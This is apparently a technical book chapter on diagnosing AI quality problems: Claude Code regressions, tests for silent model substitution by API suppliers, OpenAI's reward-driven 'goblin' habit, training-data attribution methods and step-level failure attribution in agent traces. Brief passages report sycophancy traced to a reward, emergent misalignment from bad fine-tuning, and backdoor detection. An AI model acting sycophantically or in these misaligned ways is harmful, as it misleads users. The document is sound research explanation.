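**A limit on length, 16 to 20 April.** Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, the new line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, although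 a search through many tests will find some drops by chance. Anthropic says that the line lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless in an earlier version.

Many users were angry about how long the explanation took. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later described some changes as improvements to speed and token use. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the final account but added that "a month to get this out is crummy". Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that its infrastructure was stretched, but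 said the faults had specific technical causes.

In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a user reports that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the withdrawal. The user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the line that Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be right. The user also wrote a script to counteract five problems at once and found that the output improved. InfoQ treats this improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the improvement doesn't show which of the five problems mattered.

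### Why separate faults look like one vague decline

In 2025 the three faults affected different models and hardware at different times. In 2026 the lower reasoning effort affected people who kept the default setting, while the deleted reasoning affected people who returned to old conversations. Those two faults overlapped for twelve days, and the limit on length was introduced six days after the deletions ended. To anyone who read all the complaints together, Claude Code would have seemed unreliable since early March.

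The average error rate hides such faults in the same way. If fault j affects a share sⱼ of traffic and raises the error rate there by dⱼ, and the shares do not overlap, the overall rate rises by

Σ sⱼdⱼ.

Suppose the shop's chatbot normally gets 2% of answers wrong, and three faults each raise that rate to 22% in a separate 5% of its traffic. Each fault adds one percentage point to the overall error rate, bringing it to 5%. Customers in the other 85% of traffic see no increase in errors and may truthfully contradict those who complain of one.

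If engineers repair one fault, the overall error rate falls only from 5% to 4%. By the earlier sample-size formula, they would need about 6,700 labels from each period, before and after the repair, to detect that reliably. With fewer, they might conclude that the repair had failed and put the faulty code back. In the 5% of traffic the fault affected, the rate falls from 22% to 2%, which they could detect with about 40 labels from each period.

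Investigators should therefore divide complaints and labelled answers by model, hardware, software version and type of session before matching dates or trying a rollback. This works only if the traces record the relevant property. A team that had not recorded how long a conversation had been idle could not have isolated the deleted reasoning this way.

### Testing a supplier's model from outside

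A shop that rents its model usually cannot see the supplier's change log. It can still collect answers to the same prompts at two different times and test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy*. They compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the characters or tokens match, and then calculate

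average match within the old answers + average match within the new answers − 2 × average match between old and new.

Suppose two old answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, two new ones at 34, and an old and a new one at 28. The result is 30 + 34 − (2 × 28) = 8. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a value of 8 or more.

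For an open model, the published weights can supply the reference answers instead. Gao and colleagues tested their method on models they had altered, either by *quantization* (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the output. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed, but the team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

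A failed test does not prove that the supplier substituted another model or that the answers got worse. On a programming test, differences in output explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a simpler comparison, applying the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measured features of the text.

Repeating a test with hundreds of answers every hour is expensive, so researchers have since looked for cheaper signals. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. In at least one case the change was probably harmless, since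 the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the first token of each answer. It works as follows:

1. Send many random inputs at the lowest temperature, three times each.
2. Keep the inputs that produce more than one answer, because the model's top two tokens are then almost tied.
3. Repeat those inputs later and compare the answers.

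When a model is equally likely to answer an input with either of two tokens, a tiny change to the model can make one of them more likely. If the model hasn't changed, ten identical answers in a row would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints, and for most of the commercial services they found suitable inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests. In their tests on altered models, it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the output text.

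### Honest differences between suppliers

All these tests can detect a change, but a customer who wants to accuse a supplier of substituting a cheaper model needs to rule out innocent explanations. Suppliers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, often without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a test with a single reference configuration will misclassify an honest change to these settings as a substitution.

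*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest settings. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it would find each of the supplier's answers:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the negative log probability that the claimed model gives token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that quantity for text the model writes itself. Changing the settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. Answers from a substitute model should still stand out. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold high enough to cover 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

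On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the new method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a simulated supplier sent 10% of requests to another model, the method detected this from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, with its threshold set to allow for the same honest settings, detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison. With ordinary user settings, the new method never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform. It also requires the claimed model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude.

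In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare models by the tools they choose rather than the text they write, which is useful for agents because the supplier's software may pass on only the tool calls. They detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs they tested. The false-alarm rate was 7% when an honest supplier added its own system prompt. *CertClaim* objects that the method still relies on one reference configuration. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes beyond detection by estimating the share of requests that a reseller diverts to another model.

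The shop cares less about why the supplier changed the software than about how the change affects refund answers. It can run a cheap test every hour, log any change it detects, and then put its labelled questions to the chatbot again. If the supplier still offers the earlier version, the shop can run a replay on both versions to test whether the change caused the new errors.

Outside tests would have helped little in the two Anthropic cases. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a sample of 200 independent requests would have contained fewer than two misrouted requests on average. In 2026, a test of Anthropic's model interface would have missed the faults because they were in Claude Code.

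Customers of a finished product can examine their own records instead. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the assistant had become more likely to start editing without researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified, although the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning might have distorted the measure of depth. The shift towards editing is probably the stronger evidence, because it comes from recorded actions.

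## Tracing an error to the model's training

If an error persists when the model is given the right documents and the earlier prompt, and the serving software is working properly, the model probably learned the error in training. The developer then has to find out which data or rewards caused it. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a reward signal, but it gave much more of its reasoning in a later account of a stranger habit.

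### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

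The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions, compared with that of all other responses, was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

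Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The playful prompt and the interests of the people who chose it could each explain some of this difference.

Because mentions kept rising from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It audited the rewards used in reinforcement learning (described earlier for GPT-4o) by comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both creature words and high scores. But the answers with creature words may also have been livelier in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with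 a plainer word and scoring the same answers again, but it reports no such test.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the behavior had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it, which is plausible because the same weights produce both.

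OpenAI also searched the data for GPT-5.5's *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Many examples contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and OpenAI then identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which earlier models' rewarded answers become examples for later training, making the words even more common.

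Most of this evidence is correlational:

| Finding or action | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Correlation in time | Which change in the model or its users was responsible |
| Nerdy's rate was 78 times higher | Correlation across conversations | Whether the prompt, the users or the training mattered |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Correlation among answers to the same task | Whether the reward responded to the words or to something that accompanied them |
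| Mentions rose in parallel without the prompt | Intervention on the prompt, but only correlation with the reward | Whether another reward or dataset raised both rates |
| Creature words appeared in fine-tuning data | Correlation | How much those examples changed the model |
| OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions fell | Intervention on the product | What training had contributed |
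| OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data | Two interventions on training at once | The effect of either, since OpenAI reports no result |

A controlled retraining could separate the last two. OpenAI would train four versions from the same starting point, one for each combination of including or removing the Nerdy reward and the creature examples in the fine-tuning data. It would then count mentions of goblins in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. If mentions fell only when both were missing, either one alone would be enough to sustain them. OpenAI would need several runs of each version because random starting weights and batches can produce different models from the same data, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

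GPT-5.5 kept the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt and its users were not the whole explanation. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights.

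### Influence functions

The goblin investigators had a distinctive word to look for. *Training-data attribution* is a more general approach that estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and compare, but a million examples would require a million retrainings. An *influence function* estimates the result from the trained model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

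I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is low for text that the model assigns high probability to. The gradient ∇L(z) is how the loss on z changes with each weight. H, the *Hessian*, describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the gradient for one example into an estimated shift in the trained weights. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) then gives the effect on the output. If I is positive, removing z from the n training examples should make the output less likely, with a predicted rise in the output's loss of I/n.

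Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is its guess at a shop's refund period in days. It learns from 100 policies, 90 of 30 days and 10 of 60 days, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² for a policy of y days. Training sets θ to the average, 33 days. For a 60-day policy, the gradient is 33 − 60 = −27 and the second derivative H is 1, so removing that policy should change θ by −27/100, or −0.27 days. Retraining without it gives the same change to two decimal places. If all ten 60-day policies are removed, the method predicts a θ of 30.3 days, but retraining gives 30. The method is a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the change in the data grows.

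The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but training large networks rarely reaches one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as a measure of how the model responds to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

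Methods that need less computation therefore simplify H or the gradients. The simplest leaves H out and checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions. *EK-FAC* approximates H one layer at a time using much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 280 trillion to about 34 million. *TRAK* and *TrackStar* compress the gradients with random projections. Other methods follow the course of training instead of using only the final weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight. It keeps the model's starting weights and data order fixed, so the result applies to one specific model, which is what someone investigating a deployed system needs. Each output investigated takes three to five times as much computation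 as the original training.

### How well predicted influence matches retraining

To test these methods, researchers remove some training data, retrain the model, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means no relationship. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning data from Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

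Two later comparisons cover more methods. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed one text sequence at a time from a short training run of 512 sequences, using models with up to 7 billion weights:

| Method | GPT-2, subsets removed (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, one sequence removed (Liu and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B, one sequence removed (Liu and colleagues) |
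|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | Ran out of memory |
| SOURCE, which approximates the training run in segments | 0.39 | 0.77 | Ran out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| AdamW-influence, which follows the training steps for a sample of weights | Not tested | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The first column cannot be compared with the others because the tests removed different amounts of data. Within Liu and colleagues' test, the methods that ran on both models were less accurate on the larger one. These were also short training runs on models that had already learned language. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to the full training of a model with 86 million weights. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which would multiply it about ninetyfold in 1,000 steps. Even after the researchers limited the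 gradient's size, the scores in two runs were only 0.22 and 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained subsets. MAGIC's near-perfect results for fine-tuning therefore do not show that it could trace a behaviour back through months of training.

An investigator may care more about whether the top-ranked examples matter than about the whole ranking. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the training tokens that most improved a 7-billion-weight model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

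But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had much less success when they used EK-FAC to change how often models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the 2.5% of examples that EK-FAC identified as discouraging such refusals, or doubling the weight of those it identified as encouraging them, had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of those intended. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, and better than rewriting randomly chosen ones. A ranking can therefore help a developer choose which examples to edit even if deleting them doesn't have the predicted effect.

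### Searching the training text

A developer can also search the training data for text that resembles the output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models. For a response of about 450 tokens, it finds word-for-word matches among trillions of training tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds.

The tool misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that, once variables were renamed, the tool was much worse than a method based on overlapping fingerprints at locating the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens. A match may also have little to do with the error. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision itself. Similarly, OpenAI found that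 most uses of "frog" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data were legitimate.

Simple word search can still find relevant documents better than influence methods. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. The influence method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard search method that gives rare shared words more weight, did well throughout, although the invented names made its task easier.

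Part of the problem was the usual loss, whose gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. When a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor cuts the weight of the fact's tokens to 1% of what it would otherwise be. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In a separate test on real facts, they removed TRAK's top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Factual accuracy fell by 8% when the ranking used the usual loss and by 40% when it left out the factor.

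Even a correct attribution can look irrelevant to a person reading it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They examined outputs that only the model with the full data got right. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained it, but for facts, the share that mentioned both entities in the fact never exceeded 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the most influential sentences mentioned only one entity, such as Paris without France. Some of those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general.

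### Comparing the model before and after training

A developer who has saved the weights from before and after a stage of training can look for what changed inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called *activations*. A *crosscoder* takes the activations of both versions for the same text and learns to rebuild them from a shared set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. It minimises

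‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where a is the combined activations, â is their reconstruction and f is the list of feature strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes each one easier to interpret. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the two versions of a 360-million-weight model supply 960 activations each, from which the crosscoder learns 30,720 features. An alternative method analyses only the difference, a_after − a_before. That may suit small changes better, since *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that ordinary crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning.

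*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. OpenAI could do the same with checkpoints from before and after the Nerdy training. If a new feature became active just before creature metaphors, OpenAI could switch it off to test whether it produced the metaphors.

Researchers have run this kind of test on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that changing features linked to an "evil" persona while the model ran could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers but not eliminate them. The features were therefore part of the mechanism, though probably not all of it.

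This shows how a model produces an error, but not which training data led to it. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to connect the two. It uses concepts inside a 7-billion-parameter model to rank the model's fine-tuning examples, then retrains the model to check the ranking.

### What outsiders can do

Influence functions require the model's weights and training data, and a reward audit requires the reward scores. Customers of GPT-5.5 have none of these. They could count how often the model mentioned goblins and vary the prompt, but they could not have discovered that one reward gave higher scores to outputs containing creature words.

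Publishing a model's final weights helps only partly because MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints from during training, as Quirke and colleagues point out. For models such as Llama and Qwen, outsiders can therefore use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. If the shop fine-tuned an open model on its own support conversations, it could search them for "60 days", rank them by influence and retrain without the ones it suspects. It could not do this for behavior the model already had when the shop downloaded it.

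### When no small set of examples is responsible

Even with full access, an investigator may not be able to trace an error to a few training examples. If any one of 50 documents is enough for a model to learn a fact, removing one of them changes nothing. Each document then has an influence of about zero, although together they are the whole cause.

Paulo and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Training on a random 5%, or about 295 examples, was enough to produce the original rate. Some examples mattered more than others, but most groups of a few hundred could have produced the misalignment on their own.

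The goblin habit may also have come from thousands of rewarded answers that each made creature words slightly more likely. If so, deleting the hundred most influential answers would probably change little, but OpenAI could remove the single reward that favoured them. Developers should therefore test whole sources of training data, such as one reward or one dataset, before ranking individual examples.

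## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

An agent can use the same model, prompt and software to complete one task and then fail the next because of a choice it made partway through the run. The trace should contain that choice, but the investigator has to find it among dozens or hundreds of other steps.

### Why a long run is hard to diagnose

An agent's mistake may have no visible effect until much later. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects failed runs from several sources. The median run length for each source ranged from 51 to 257.5 recorded steps, and the root cause came a median of 24 to 186 steps before the end. After the mistake, an agent can do everything else correctly while still relying on one wrong belief.

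Long runs make the first error especially hard to find. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models graded runs by tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points, while their accuracy at judging single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points.

Several agents may share the work. For example, one plans, another searches, and a third checks the result, and each sees only what the others pass on. A later step sometimes repairs an agent's mistake, so an investigator who stops at the first visible mistake may blame one that did no harm.

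### Two definitions of the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the problem its usual definition in 2025, when they introduced a benchmark called Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the agents continue from there. Step i of a failed run is a *decisive error* if Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0. When several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

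i* = min{i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0}.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rival definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min{t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}.

Under this definition, a mistake is not yet decisive while a later component still has the job of catching it.

Suppose a team of agents handles refunds for the shop, which accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. On 20 December a customer asks to return a lamp bought on "03/12", meaning 3 December, so the agents should approve the return.

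| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Reads "03/12" as 12 March | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 2. Policy search | Finds the 30-day period | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 3. Calculator | Finds that the period ended on 11 April, which is right for the date it received | Nothing to correct | Yes |
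| 4. Checker | Approves the date without comparing it with the order record | Yes | No |
| 5. Writer | Passes on the refusal | Nothing to correct | No |

Under the Who&When definition, the step that made the run fail is the planner's mistake at step 1. Correcting the checker would also have saved the run, but the planner's mistake came first. Under the TraceElephant definition, it is the checker's mistake at step 4, because the run could still recover until then. The first answer suggests teaching the planner to read dates, and the second suggests making the checker consult the order record.

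Both definitions are hard to apply in some cases. If the writer would also have sent the reply to the wrong customer, correcting only the date or only the address would not prevent the failure, so the first definition would identify no step. The second always identifies one, since no continuation is left after the last step. But "every continuation" is a strict condition for agents that behave partly at random. If the writer would notice the wrong date once in a thousand runs, failure is not strictly inevitable until step 5. Annotators therefore have to judge what each component could reasonably be expected to do.

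### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 come from teams that software assembled. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases. They judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without running it.

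Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model for the same labels. The simplest gives the model the whole log and asks which agent and step caused the failure. The second reveals the log one step at a time and stops when the model flags an error. The third repeatedly splits the log in half, and the model picks which half to search next. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

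Those results used models available in 2025. By October 2026, the best scores on Who&When were much higher. The table gives results from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). EMFA is the paper's own method, and CHIEF is an earlier one that turns the log into a causal graph.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
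|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of the three original methods | 48.3% | 6.9% | 59.5% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

In the automatic teams' runs, which are fairly short, none of the three original methods found the step that caused the failure more often than random guessing. EMFA found the right step in about 45% of all 184 runs.

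### Fuller traces

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In the refund example, such a log would show the checker's approval but not whether the harness had given the checker the order record. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from these logs.

Their own benchmark also records the inputs. It contains 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and one system with a single coding agent. Three experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. They settled uncertain cases by discussion.

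Given full traces, GPT-4o identified the component responsible in 66% of failures and the step responsible in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the loss in step accuracy came from the missing inputs. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to each task, or told whether the code had passed its tests. Without this information, its step accuracy with full traces was about 26%.

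Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy, the share of errors traced to the correct step, was 52% for errors in the last third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. Planning mistakes tend to come early, and in Magentic-One they may become apparent only after a later search fails.

### Modelling how errors spread

EMFA tries to distinguish the source of an error from the steps that merely pass it on. It works as follows:

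1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Divide the log into subtasks and record which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. Follow these links back from the visible failure, then go forward again and mark where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears.
4. Search separately for loops in which agents repeat the same work without progress.
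5. Keep at most two suspects from each search, then ask the model which repair would have saved the run.

In the refund example, the links lead from the refusal back through the calculation to the misread date. The calculation counts as a carrier because it was correct for the date it received.

Liao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the suspects from step 3, step accuracy fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on Magentic-One's runs and from 50.0% to 13.5% on the other runs. Without the suspects from the search for loops, it fell to 31.0% and 33.3%, respectively.

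The last stage of EMFA relies on the model's opinion of what a repair would have done, just as the human labels rely on the experts' opinions. It also applies fixed rules for dividing responsibility, such as between an agent that writes a plan and one that carries it out. These rules may fit Who&When's labels better than they fit another company's failures. The method's best results came from GPT-4o, an old model. Three newer open-weight models found the right step in only about 40% of the automatic teams' runs, perhaps because the researchers developed the prompts with GPT-4o.

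### Predicting the agent and the step together

Evidence about agents and evidence about their steps can each help identify faults in the other. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a small neural network. The network describes each step using the steps before it, which help show whether it was reasonable, and the steps after it, which show what it led to. It then combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent, which it uses to score the agent's steps. Scoring steps without the agent description lowered step accuracy by about five percentage points.

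The network was trained on 3,208 runs from TracerTraj, a dataset introduced in *AgenTracer*. The dataset's labels come from replaying runs with corrections and from deliberately inserting faults. On 790 held-out runs, the network identified the right agent in 81.0% and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%.

The network's scores were more useful as hints to a larger model that read the log, even though the network's first choice was usually wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the right step in 22.3% of the Who&When runs. With the scores, it found the right step in 43.5%, close to EMFA's overall result, and its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent rose from 58.7% to 67.4%.

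### Perturbing the components

A developer can also look for weak components without a recorded failure. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) changes a system's inputs in ways that should not matter, then compares each component's output with its output for the original input. For example, the shop could write the same purchase date as "3 December", "3 Dec" and "03/12", and check that the planner extracts the same day each time.

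A test counts as failed if any component breaks one of its checks. The *failure contribution* of component i is then

FCᵢ = failed tests in which component i breaks a check / all failed tests,

and its share of the blame is αᵢ = FCᵢ / ΣFCⱼ. If the planner breaks a check in 80 of 100 failed tests and the checker in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, and their shares are 67% and 33%.

Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on a railway inspection system with one object detector and five image classifiers. In artificial fog, the detector scored 0.45, the classifier for speed signs 0.30 and the classifier for main signals 0.10. Shares should add up to 1, but these scores add up to 0.85, so it is safer to read them as a ranking.

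SETA needs only rules about what should stay the same, not correct answers. However, its scores are correlations, and a component can break a check because an earlier one gave it bad input. A test can also count as failed when the final output is fine. The published trials cover image and text recognition, where the researchers could make every run repeatable. With a language model, some outputs would change even without a perturbation, so the shop would also need to rerun the original messages for comparison. SETA could then show that the planner is sensitive to date formats, but not that a misread date caused a particular customer to be refused.

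### Replay with one step corrected

Chen and colleagues test suspected steps in addition to reading the trace. A judge proposes up to three suspects and describes what each step should have produced. Software then reruns the task up to the suspected step, alters the request there to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observes the next three steps. This raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which amounts to about seven more correct attributions among the 220 failures.

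They stop after three steps because random variation accumulates and because they found that even a good correction often did not rescue the whole task. The test can therefore show that a correction improves the next few steps, but not that it changes the final outcome, which both definitions of the faulty step concern. To test that, the shop would have to let its agents finish and, as in any replay, compare success rates over repeated runs with and without the correction.

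Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should support the claim with experiments of this kind. But a message such as "check the date again" might help just by making the agent more careful. Their method, REFLECT, controls for this by also inserting placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step.

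Testing a corrected step is also harder when the mistake changed something outside the conversation. If an agent cancelled the wrong order, correcting the text of that step leaves the order cancelled, and the agent continues from a situation that could never have occurred. A full test also has to restore the database to its state before the mistake.

The restored state also has to behave like the original, and matching copies do not prove that it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies of each state always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the saved state omitted the position of the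 random-number generator. An investigator should therefore compare the unaltered baseline replay with the original run, not just with other copies.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure how much each step changes the agent's chance of success, instead of searching for a wrong step. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from the end of step t. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). Dividing this loss by V(0), the probability of success at the start, gives the step's share of the responsibility. In a failed run, V ends at zero, so the shares add up to 1.

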